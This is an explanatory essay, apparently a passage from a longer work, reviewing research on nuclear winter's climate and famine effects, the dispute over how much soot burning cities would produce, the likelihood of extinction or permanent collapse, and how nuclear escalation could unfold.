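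The land would begin to cool within weeks. The ocean would cool much more slowly, because its well-mixed surface layer is about 70 meters deep, while the soil that warms and cools with the seasons holds only about as much heat as a meter of seawater. The global average temperature would therefore reach its lowest point two to four years after the war. The cooling would also reinforce itself, because snow and sea ice would spread and reflect more sunlight, and the colder air would hold less water vapor, a greenhouse gas.

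In the models, 5 Tg of smoke cools the world by about 1.4°C on average at its peak. The cooling is much larger in the northern countries that grow a large share of the world's grain. In one simulation, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter. Major volcanic eruptions provide a real test of the link between blocked sunlight and cooling, since they also put particles in the stratosphere that block sunlight and measurably cool the surface.

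Less water also evaporates from a colder surface, so less rain falls. After large volcanic eruptions, rainfall has dropped most clearly in the wet tropics and the monsoon regions. How clouds would react is harder to predict, especially if much of the smoke stayed in the troposphere.

Finally, the soot would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In some simulations, the soot heats parts of the stratosphere by as much as 80°C, and the reactions that destroy ozone run faster in warm air. Nitrogen oxides from the nuclear fireballs would destroy more ozone. In one recent calculation, the world loses about a quarter of its ozone after a war that produces 5 Tg of soot.

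Observations support the predicted ozone loss less well than the predicted cooling. The Australian smoke thinned the ozone over the southern middle latitudes by about 3–5%, but partly through reactions on organic particles, and nuclear war simulations do not yet include those reactions. The simulations may therefore overestimate the damage from heat while leaving out some of the damage from organic smoke.

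### From the 1983 study to today's scenarios

In a 1958 memo, an adviser told President Eisenhower that nobody knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or to crops (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). For decades, scientists mainly studied fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from forests burning for two months could cut midday sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere by half or far more.

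In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added burning cities to the calculation. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, equal to about a third of a million Hiroshima bombs, produced about 225 million tonnes (Tg) of smoke, more than half of it from cities and suburbs. Temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell to about −23°C. Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions the same year. A 1985 National Research Council study found a smaller but still drastic drop of 10 to 20°C within a few weeks.

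The findings had political consequences because they suggested, as Sagan argued, that a country could destroy itself by attacking another, even if nobody fired back. Edward Teller, who had raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere in 1942, called Sagan a "propagandizer". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Teller did not directly deny that smoke could cool the planet but insisted that there were too many unknowns to be sure. Research slowed when the Cold War ended.

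Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with a study of a much smaller war. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, used a modern climate model to study a 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan. The bombs had less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. With 5 Tg of soot, the model showed peak cooling of 1.25°C, about 10% less rain and snow, and effects lasting roughly ten years.

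This work also changed what "nuclear winter" means. In the 1983 study, only about 5% of the smoke went straight into the stratosphere, and the darkness was deepest in the first few weeks. In the newer models, sunlight lifts the soot so high that it stays for years. The effects of a regional war now look less extreme than those of the superpower war in the 1983 study, but they last longer.

For a war between the United States and Russia, researchers usually assume 150 Tg of soot. Joshua Coupe, who led a 2019 simulation of such a war, told the science magazine Eos that global temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. That is at least as cold as the depths of the last Ice Age. Thirty times as much soot causes only about seven times as much cooling because so little sunlight is left to block.

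| | 5 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
| War usually assumed | India and Pakistan, 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on cities | United States and Russia, thousands of warheads, many of them on cities |
| Peak global cooling | About 1.4°C | Nearly 10°C |
| Loss of sunlight at the ground | About 5% in the second year | About 75% in the first years |
| Loss of rain and snow | About 10% | About 58% |
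| Loss of ozone | About 25% | Up to 75% |
| Duration of the main effects | About ten years | Ten years or more |

After the larger war, the smoke would at first shield the ground from some of the extra ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light at the ground would peak about eight years later, when most of the smoke had gone but the ozone had not recovered.

The oceans would take longer to recover than the air. Even in one of the 5 Tg simulations, the deep ocean was still cooling 25 years after the war. Jehn (2026) points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so little is known about what happens later.

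### The dispute over how cities burn

All the figures in the table assume that the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, doubt that much of it would. Their paper *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the same war between India and Pakistan. It modeled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke before simulating the climate, instead of starting with 5 Tg of soot. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometers, and 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose higher. The changes in temperature, sunlight and rain were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

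At the rate that other models give, about 0.27°C per teragram, this much soot would cool the world by about 0.06°C. (The National Academies report also mentions a Los Alamos simulation with about 0.8 Tg in the stratosphere, which would still be less than a sixth of the usual amount.)

The Los Alamos researchers also ran their climate model with the full 5 Tg of soot. The simulated climate cooled by up to 2°C, at least as much as Robock's group at Rutgers University and Toon's group in Colorado had found. The two sides therefore broadly agree about what 5 Tg of soot would do. Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* that they disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

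Researchers at Rutgers and Colorado assume fires like Hiroshima's in densely populated areas with plenty of fuel. Researchers at Los Alamos based their fuel estimate on a generic American suburb, with about 1 gram per square centimeter. They argue that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete, unlike wartime Hiroshima, and that the blast would knock down many buildings before they could burn. Reisner and colleagues add that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions have had only limited long-term effects on the climate.

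Concrete buildings burn less readily than wooden ones, but they are full of furniture, plastics and fabrics, and an American suburb is a poor model for the center of Karachi or Mumbai. The Los Alamos group responded to this objection in 2019 with simulations that used far more fuel. With about 73 grams of fuel per square centimeter, a simulated firestorm formed, with air moving at almost 180 meters per second, but little soot reached the stratosphere.

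Only about a tenth of the fuel burned in that simulation, because oxygen reached only the outer ring of the fire. Critics reply that the simulated fires lasted just 40 minutes and that most of the remaining fuel would have burned if the model had run longer. Robock's group also complains that it cannot check the results, because the Los Alamos data and computer code are not easily available.

Results from a third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, partly support both sides. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) modeled fires with different amounts of fuel. With 1 gram per square centimeter, the smoke rose only a few kilometers, and rain soon removed it, with no effect on the global climate. With 16 grams, the smoke rose high enough for sunlight to lift it into the stratosphere, and the world cooled.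 The cooling was shorter than in the Rutgers and Colorado work because the soot lasted only two or three years in the Livermore model.

In these calculations, more fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which sends the soot higher. A reasonable disagreement about the fuel in city buildings can therefore lead to disagreement about whether there would be any nuclear winter at all. Jehn notes that published estimates of how well cities burn range from values that rule out nuclear winter to values that guarantee it.

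The Livermore case with 16 grams is close to an upper limit, as Wagman and colleagues acknowledge, because all the fuel burns and all 100 bombs cause fires like Hiroshima's. If half of the fires were the size of Nagasaki's, the total burned area would fall by more than a third. The war would then produce about 3 Tg of soot and cool the world by perhaps 0.8°C, or less if smoke from the smaller fires didn't rise as high. However, a model that uses the fuel of a suburb probably underestimates the soot from an attack on crowded city centers. The actual effect of a regional war may well fall between these estimates, but nobody yet knows where.

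Ross thinks the two sides have divided by employer since the 1980s. University scientists have tended to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt them. The laboratories have an interest in nuclear strategy, and some of their opponents hope the research will discourage a first strike. The Livermore study does not fit this pattern well, since it came from a weapons laboratory but found that smoke from burning, fuel-rich cities could cool the planet. The more practical problem is that few people work on the subject. According to Jehn, many studies reuse the same climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

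### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee, which ran no simulations of its own, did not take a side in its June 2025 report. It considered knowledge of the climate system relatively robust and found the largest uncertainties elsewhere, especially in how fires would behave, what they would emit, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Errors at each step carry over to the next, so the predictions for later steps are less certain.

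The National Academies report is not fully consistent about regional wars. In the climate chapter, the committee remarks in passing that such a war would not be expected to put much soot in the stratosphere, but in the conclusion it writes that even regional wars would cause substantial drops in temperature.

Robock, Xia and Mian quote the report's warning that nuclear war could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history". They consider it settled that a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects and conclude that the remaining question is how to model them better. This is fair for a war that burns many cities but too strong for a small war, and they identify the behavior of fires as a key unknown.

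The committee left out radioactive fallout because Congress had asked only about other effects, so the omission is not evidence that fallout would be harmless or stay near the explosions.

To help future researchers, the committee described four possible attacks, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but it did not estimate the consequences of any of them. Its main recommendation is that many groups run the same scenarios on different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. That would show which findings depend on one group's choices. But according to Robock, Xia and Mian, the main American agencies have no funding for such work, and the Pentagon's models of nuclear war cover blast and some fallout but not climate.

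In 2026, a group at the University of Exeter in the UK added another model, which simulated a regional nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia with an amount of smoke comparable to the usual 5 Tg. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C. The effects lasted about six years, according to the university's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. This strengthens the case that soot in the stratosphere would cool distant countries, but because the simulation starts with the smoke already produced, it does not help determine how much soot would get there.

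The Exeter group also tracked radioactive material attached to the soot, and about 40% of the long-lived part came down in the Southern Hemisphere. Fallout could therefore travel far, but the 40% figure doesn't measure how dangerous it would be on arrival, because material spread over half the planet would be very thin.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is conducting the first UN study of the subject since 1988, covering climate, fallout, health, farming and the world economy. It should report in 2027.

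### When the harm would cross borders

If a war put several teragrams of soot into the stratosphere, no country could keep it out. In the simulations, strong winds carry the soot around the Northern Hemisphere within months. South America, southern Africa and Australia begin to cool noticeably after six to nine months. After two or three years, the soot is spread almost evenly between the hemispheres. The north would still suffer most, because it has more land and its winters would cool the most. But neutral countries everywhere would have less sunlight and rain.

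The amount of soot a war would produce depends on where the bombs fall as well as how many there are. A single bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people without affecting the global climate. Hundreds of bombs dropped on missile silos in open country might not affect it much either, because there is little to burn. The National Academies committee expects military planners to choose mostly targets outside cities and hold back about half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed that countries would use all of theirs.

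Even under these more cautious assumptions, a large war could still endanger countries outside it. If only a tenth of 2,000 warheads hit cities, they would start 200 city fires, twice as many as in the standard regional war scenario. Most American and Russian warheads are also several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and could burn larger areas.

Even the low Los Alamos estimate for a small war gives little reassurance about a large one. In that estimate, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons lifted about 0.22 Tg of soot above 12 kilometers. At the same rate, about 2,300 such bombs on cities would lift 5 Tg. So would around 340 warheads of 100 kilotons, if the burned area grows in proportion to explosive power. This is only rough arithmetic.

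Nuclear weapons can therefore cause systemic harm in the sense of the ruin test, but not every use of them would. A war that burned hundreds of large cities would very probably cool the whole world. Whether 100 small bombs on South Asian cities would do so is still an open question, and depends mostly on how much there is to burn.

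## Whether nuclear war would be ruin or a disaster with survivors

A war that burned hundreds of large cities would do systemic harm, but to count as ruin, the harm would also have to be irreversible. People who say that nuclear war would end the world may have any of three outcomes in mind:

- Human extinction: nobody survives, or too few people survive to keep the species going.
- Permanent collapse of civilization: people survive, but their descendants never again build large, technically advanced societies.
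- Mass death followed by recovery: war and famine kill a large share of humanity, perhaps most of it, but the survivors' descendants rebuild, even if it takes them centuries.

Extinction and permanent collapse are absorbing barriers, meaning that humanity could never recover from them. A war that killed nine people in ten would not be an absorbing barrier if humanity later recovered. Ten years after a war, nobody could tell a permanent collapse from a slow recovery, because small groups of people might be farming among ruins in either case.

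### How many people would go hungry

In the worst estimates, most deaths are from starvation, many of them in countries that no bomb has hit. The best-known estimate comes from Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022), who calculated how soot would affect each country's food supply.

They used a climate model to calculate the temperature, rain and sunlight that would follow six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. They then used a crop model to estimate the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch of wild sea fish. For livestock, they assumed production would shrink in line with the feed supply, a little under half of which comes from pasture and the rest from crops.

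With 5 Tg of soot, crops would provide about 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since UN records began in 1961. The loss would reach 50% with 47 Tg, and about 90% with 150 Tg three to four years after the war. Fishing would suffer less than farming, but it could not replace the lost calories, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

To estimate deaths from lost calories, Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year and that international trade in food would stop. The figures below come from a version in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing.

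| Soot | War assumed | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 bombs of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 bombs of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 bombs of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
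| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 bombs of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 bombs of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The study uses 2010 populations, and the largest war would starve about 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the countries it covers. The United States, Russia and China would each lose about 99% of their food, and India about 65%.

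The often-repeated figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan is based on scenarios in which 250 to 500 bombs of 100 kilotons each all hit urban targets. The two countries have about 360 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 in the largest scenario.

The assumption that trade stops also matters a great deal. The same researchers calculate that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, would go without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg scenario, where people also eat some of the animals' grain. The deaths in the smallest war therefore come mostly from the end of trade. Even with 47 Tg, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world. With 150 Tg, ordinary farming could not feed everyone, however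 people shared the harvest.

The count could still be too low, because it stops at the end of the second year, before harvests reach their lowest point, and leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer. But it also leaves out most of the ways farmers might adapt.

*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Kemanian and colleagues at Penn State, 2025) studied maize in more detail with a different model, simulating the crop at 38,572 locations, again with six amounts of soot. Annual production fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

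They also estimated that extra ultraviolet light, caused by the war's damage to the ozone layer, could harm plants and reduce production by another 7%. The university's announcement, Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable*, adds the two losses for a worst case of 87%. That total is probably too high for any single year, because the ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war, when the cold should already be easing.

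Farmers could recover some of the loss by planting varieties that ripen faster. Shi and colleagues found that this would raise maize production by about 10% over the recovery period, compared with no adaptation. But if the harvest has shrunk by four fifths, a 10% gain still leaves very little, and farmers might not be able to get the seed. The team proposes stockpiling kits of suitable seeds for each region, though Shi doubts countries will coordinate to do it.

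Both studies start with the soot already in the stratosphere, so they cannot settle the dispute about how cities burn. They show that even after the largest war, the sky would clear and crops would grow again in about a decade, so the cold itself is reversible. A nuclear war would therefore be ruin only if everyone died before the sky cleared or the survivors lost something they could never rebuild.

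### Why some people would probably survive

The cold would harm some countries less than others. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, Australia's wheat harvest falls only a little, or even grows, because cooler weather suits the crop there. Without trade, Australians would get almost half their calories from wheat. New Zealand would also do better than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

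The world has about nine months' worth of food in storage, according to a study that Jehn cites in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. If a tenth of the population survived, that food would last them more than seven years, provided it did not spoil and they could reach it.

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the risk of extinction after a collapse for the Forethought Foundation in 2020, calls this time the "grace period", when survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish. In one of her cases, a nuclear war and nuclear winter kill 90% of people, somewhat more than in Xia and colleagues' worst scenario. About 800 million people would survive, and Rodriguez thinks it very unlikely that they would all die out. If a war with both nuclear and biological weapons killed 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000, she still considers extinction fairly unlikely. She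 expects extinction to become more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Her main reason is that the survivors would live in many separate groups, and a population of 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to restart the species. If there are *k* groups, each has a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

probability of extinction = *q*^*k*

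Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000 instead, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out rises to 45%. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest chance of dying out that anyone should assume for a group that large. At 90%, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

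The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought might destroy one group and spare the rest, but nuclear winter would affect them all. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

Fallout could be a shared danger of this kind, but it is probably not large enough. A 1983 study estimated that a war with 10,000 megatons of explosive power would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez scales this down to 7.5% for current American and Russian arsenals, which she puts at about 2,500 megatons. Abandoned nuclear plants might also melt down, but Australia has only one reactor.

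Rodriguez spent only a few hours on several of these questions and describes her work as a first step. Her conclusion is still fairly robust, because extinction requires every surviving group to die out, including those with the mildest cold and the most food.

People might also learn to produce food with very little sunlight. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, studies such "resilient foods". Some need only familiar methods, such as moving hardy crops to warmer regions, building simple greenhouses and farming seaweed. Others are industrial, such as protein from microbes grown in tanks, which can feed on natural gas.

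Jehn, who wrote his review with ALLFED's help, finds nothing in physics or current technology that would prevent humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter. He cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, who concluded that quick adaptation, continued trade and food aid could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, assumed no trade and little adaptation. Whether famine kills billions of people or very few therefore depends largely on how well governments cooperate after a nuclear war.

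A diet of resilient foods could probably supply the necessary nutrients too. But *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham and colleagues, 2022) states that the results depend on how much industry, energy and trade survive. ALLFED has a stake in these foods. Nobody has yet produced them at close to the necessary scale. Scientists have not calibrated crop models for such dim light, and in early 2026 Penn State and ALLFED were still running the first trials in growth chambers.

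These doubts matter more for how many people would die than for whether humanity would survive. If resilient foods and the remaining farms fed only one person in a hundred, about 80 million people would survive.

### How survivors could fail to recover

Survivors with enough food might still lose much of what keeps a modern society running. In a 2025 study, Jehn and colleagues modeled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a war that produced 37 Tg of soot. Most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their food imports, because the cold hit the main exporters hardest. Governments might make this worse by banning exports, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, when the shortage was far smaller. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and colleagues, 2023) examined whether frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand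 if it lost all trade, even with Australia.

Nuclear war would also damage industry. Factories in the countries under attack supply much of the world's fertilizer, pesticides, fuel, medicines and spare parts. Jehn cites research suggesting that shortages of such farm supplies could reduce harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. A country like Australia could grow enough wheat but run out of the fuel to harvest it. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water.

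The survivors might also fight another war. The National Academies committee assumed that countries would hold back half their nuclear weapons, so thousands could remain after a large war between Russia and the United States. Rodriguez thinks survivors would probably be too scattered for further attacks to kill them all. She is less confident of this if nearly everyone has crowded into one habitable region, because nuclear weapons used there could make it unlivable.

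Survivors of a nuclear war could face other disasters before they had recovered. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) consider it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but they think it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats. A world recovering from war might be unable to deflect an asteroid, for example. Some of the great extinctions of the past probably became so severe because several stresses reinforced one another. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, hit a world already strained by huge volcanic eruptions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still call total human extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together.

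None of this shows that a collapse would be permanent. Rodriguez deliberately left that question out of her analysis, and there is little evidence on it. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would rediscover it if they lost it. Survivors would also have books, tools and large amounts of refined metal. But people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first.

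Historical comparisons with nuclear war are imperfect. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states fell to conquest as well as disease, so their fall is weak evidence about whether survivors could rebuild if nobody conquered them.

A slow recovery would expose survivors to natural dangers for longer, but the added risk of extinction is small. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate, based on how long early humans and their relatives survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Over 10,000 years, roughly the time from the first farms to the first factories, that compounds to at most a little over 1%. Survivors could have thousands of years to rebuild, unless the war had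 left them much more vulnerable than their ancestors.

Whether survivors rebuilt would depend on human decisions, which the National Academies committee found especially hard to predict. That is a good reason neither to state a confident probability of permanent collapse nor to treat recovery as certain.

### What Sagan, Ord and the forecasters concluded

Carl Sagan, one of the scientists behind the original nuclear winter study, thought in 1983 that extinction was a real possibility. In an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that anyone who tried to put a number on such a loss should include the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. With about five billion people alive at a time, that makes:

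5 billion × (10 million ÷ 100) = 500 trillion future people

Sagan concluded that the stakes were about a million times greater in extinction than in a war that killed hundreds of millions. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly thought the loss of all future generations would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of 99% of people alive, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains.

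Sagan estimated how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, but not how likely that is. His estimate depends on counting people who would never be born as a loss, which many people reject. Some critics worry that this reasoning distracts from people who are suffering now. But anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to treat extinction as different in kind from mass death.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was less pessimistic about survival. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and permanent collapse, at about 1 in 1,000 over the following century. Ord reasoned that New Zealand and southeastern Australia would probably escape attack, and that the nearby sea would protect them from the worst cold. He found it hard to see why they would not survive with most of their technology and institutions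 intact. This is a good argument against permanent collapse as well as extinction, provided these places could manage without imported fuel and parts.

Ord meant his numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to see an element of guesswork in them. Their own 2025 review gives no number for extinction from nuclear war. Ord's figure also includes the chance that no nuclear war happens:

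overall risk = chance of war × chance of catastrophe if war happens

For example, if the chance of a large war during the century were 10%, an overall 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe would mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if such a war happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered more opinions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, and experts in various fields. They shared their arguments in teams before making final forecasts. These were the median answers for the period up to 2100:

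| | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The tournament's organizers called the second outcome extinction, although a few thousand survivors might still be enough for the species to recover. The organizers did not ask separately about permanent collapse, so these forecasts cannot be compared directly with Ord's.

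Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the superforecasters expected about 2% of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and the experts about 7%. These figures are rough because the median forecasts in the two rows may come from different people, and there were only 13 nuclear experts.

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction. The organizers think this may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter. Some forecasters expected even a war between India and Pakistan to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. Many forecasters also pointed out that the Southern Hemisphere would probably have fewer targets, and that people live in places as remote as the Arctic tundra and small Pacific islands.

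Other estimates vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute lists figures from 0.005% to 1.58% for extinction or similar outcomes over about a century. These estimates measure slightly different things, but a 300-fold range shows how little evidence constrains them.

### Which losses the 2014 paper counts as ruin

The verdict on nuclear weapons depends on where the line for ruin falls:

| If ruin means | Could a large nuclear war cause it? | Verdict on nuclear weapons |
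|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Probably not, though nobody can rule it out | They meet the ruin test only if a very small chance is enough |
| Permanent collapse of civilization | Possibly, but the evidence is thin | They meet it if their defenders must show that recovery is nearly certain |
| Mass death, even with recovery | Yes, if estimates of the soot are roughly right | They clearly meet it, but the argument from irreversible loss no longer applies |

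Taleb and colleagues give "the extinction of human beings or all life on the planet" as their example of total irreversible ruin. Permanent collapse of civilization also fits their definition, even if people survive. They warn against "risking the existence of civilization".

Taleb and colleagues use looser language in their introduction, where they want to protect society "or a significant segment of it", which could cover a war that killed billions. But their main argument is about total loss. They write that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of one tenth, because the value of the future is also lost. Sagan used the same reasoning. If humanity recovers from a war, it still has a future. Taleb and colleagues would still count precaution in that case, but people could weigh it against other considerations.

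Their wording also covers a loss that would be permanent even if humanity recovered. They describe ruin for nature as the irreversible end of life "at some scale", and Jehn cites a 2023 study suggesting that nuclear war would probably cause a mass extinction. But there is little modern research on what nuclear war would do to ecosystems, and the loss of many species would not by itself be ruin for humanity or civilization.

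The paper's wording therefore supports a threshold of extinction or permanent collapse. Nuclear weapons meet the ruin test at that threshold under the burden of proof set by Taleb and colleagues, who demand near-certainty of safety even where ruin is unlikely. They do allow people to treat some risks as practically zero, but their example is the ordinary variation that life has survived for billions of years. Nuclear war has no such record, and forecasts of extinction as high as 0.55% are hard to call practically zero.

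Someone who demands a full account of how the ruin would happen could reasonably disagree. Researchers can trace the path from burning cities to failed harvests and possibly billions of deaths, which is already far more than Taleb and colleagues offered against modified crops. But nobody has shown why the survivors could never rebuild once sunlight returned.

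## How one detonation could become a general nuclear war

A single nuclear weapon does local harm, while nuclear winter would require many burning cities. Nuclear weapons are therefore a systemic danger only if the first detonation can lead to many more. Strategists call this escalation, the move from limited to wider or heavier use of force in a conflict.

A simple model shows why small differences in how leaders react could matter so much. Suppose each detonation provokes *m* more on average. If *m* is below 1, the exchange dies out, as a chain reaction does, and the average total is:

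detonations, including the first = 1 / (1 − *m*)

If each detonation provokes an average of *m* more, the average total is two detonations when *m* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *m* is above 1, the exchange can grow until the weapons run out. Nobody can measure *m*, because real governments fire weapons in groups and can change their minds. But a crisis that makes leaders slightly more likely to retaliate could turn a local disaster into a worldwide one.

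### What could lead to the next launch

Lack of time is one pressure toward escalation. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a government that waits for the first explosions before firing back may lose them. Both countries can therefore launch on warning, firing as soon as their sensors report an attack. If someone had already used a nuclear weapon, officers would probably be more willing to believe an alarm, including a false one.

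A threat to the command system adds to this pressure, because a government can retaliate only if its leaders survive and their orders get through. If an enemy starts destroying headquarters and communications, leaders may fire while they still can, or allow local commanders to fire without further orders. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an enemy that attacks them to win a conventional battle may look as if it is preparing a nuclear first strike.

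Alliances can bring in countries that nobody has attacked. The United States has promised to protect more than thirty countries in Europe, Asia and the Pacific, including by possibly using nuclear weapons. Most of those countries belong to NATO, as do Britain and France, which have their own nuclear forces. A nuclear attack on one NATO member would force several governments to decide whether to respond.

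Finally, leaders can misread one another. A government that is losing a war might fire one nuclear weapon at a military target to show that it is serious and wants the fighting to stop. The other side sees only the explosion and may assume that more weapons are coming.

### Two near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the message. They had been out of contact with Moscow, their batteries were low, and the heat on board was extreme. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of its officers, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who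 happened to be on board, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

The other near miss came from a technical error. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have ordered a launch himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with the United States were very bad that month because the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner.

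Both incidents could have started a nuclear war that no government had planned. They aren't enough to estimate how likely such a war is, because nobody knows how many similar incidents remain secret or how many further safeguards would have had to fail. Each time, someone at the scene prevented escalation, which may mean that the safeguards are good or that the world was lucky in who was on duty.

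### Whether a limited nuclear war could stay limited

People who think a nuclear war could stay limited point out that both sides would have an overwhelming reason to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can agree on limits without talking, if the limits are obvious enough for both to notice. In the Korean War, for example, the United States did not bomb Chinese territory on a large scale, and neither side attacked the other's main bases outside Korea. Countries with nuclear weapons have also fought each other without using them, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025.

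American planners have taken seriously the possibility that one detonation could lead to general nuclear war since at least 1974, when official policy called for smaller strike options so that a president would have choices other than surrender and all-out war.

Skeptics answer that no one in those wars crossed the most obvious limit, the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Once someone had crossed it, no later limit would be as clear. Ten explosions do not look obviously different from fifteen, especially to a government that has lost some of its radars. The strategist Desmond Ball argued in 1981 that command systems were too fragile to control a nuclear war for long, since even a modest attack could destroy the communication links leaders would need to negotiate an end to it.

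Skeptics also cite war games. In 1983, senior American officials took part in a secret game called Proud Prophet, which tested the country's actual plans. According to Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was involved, limited nuclear strikes did not make the other side back down, and the game ended in an exchange that would have killed about half a billion people. But players know that nobody will die, which might make them bolder than real leaders.

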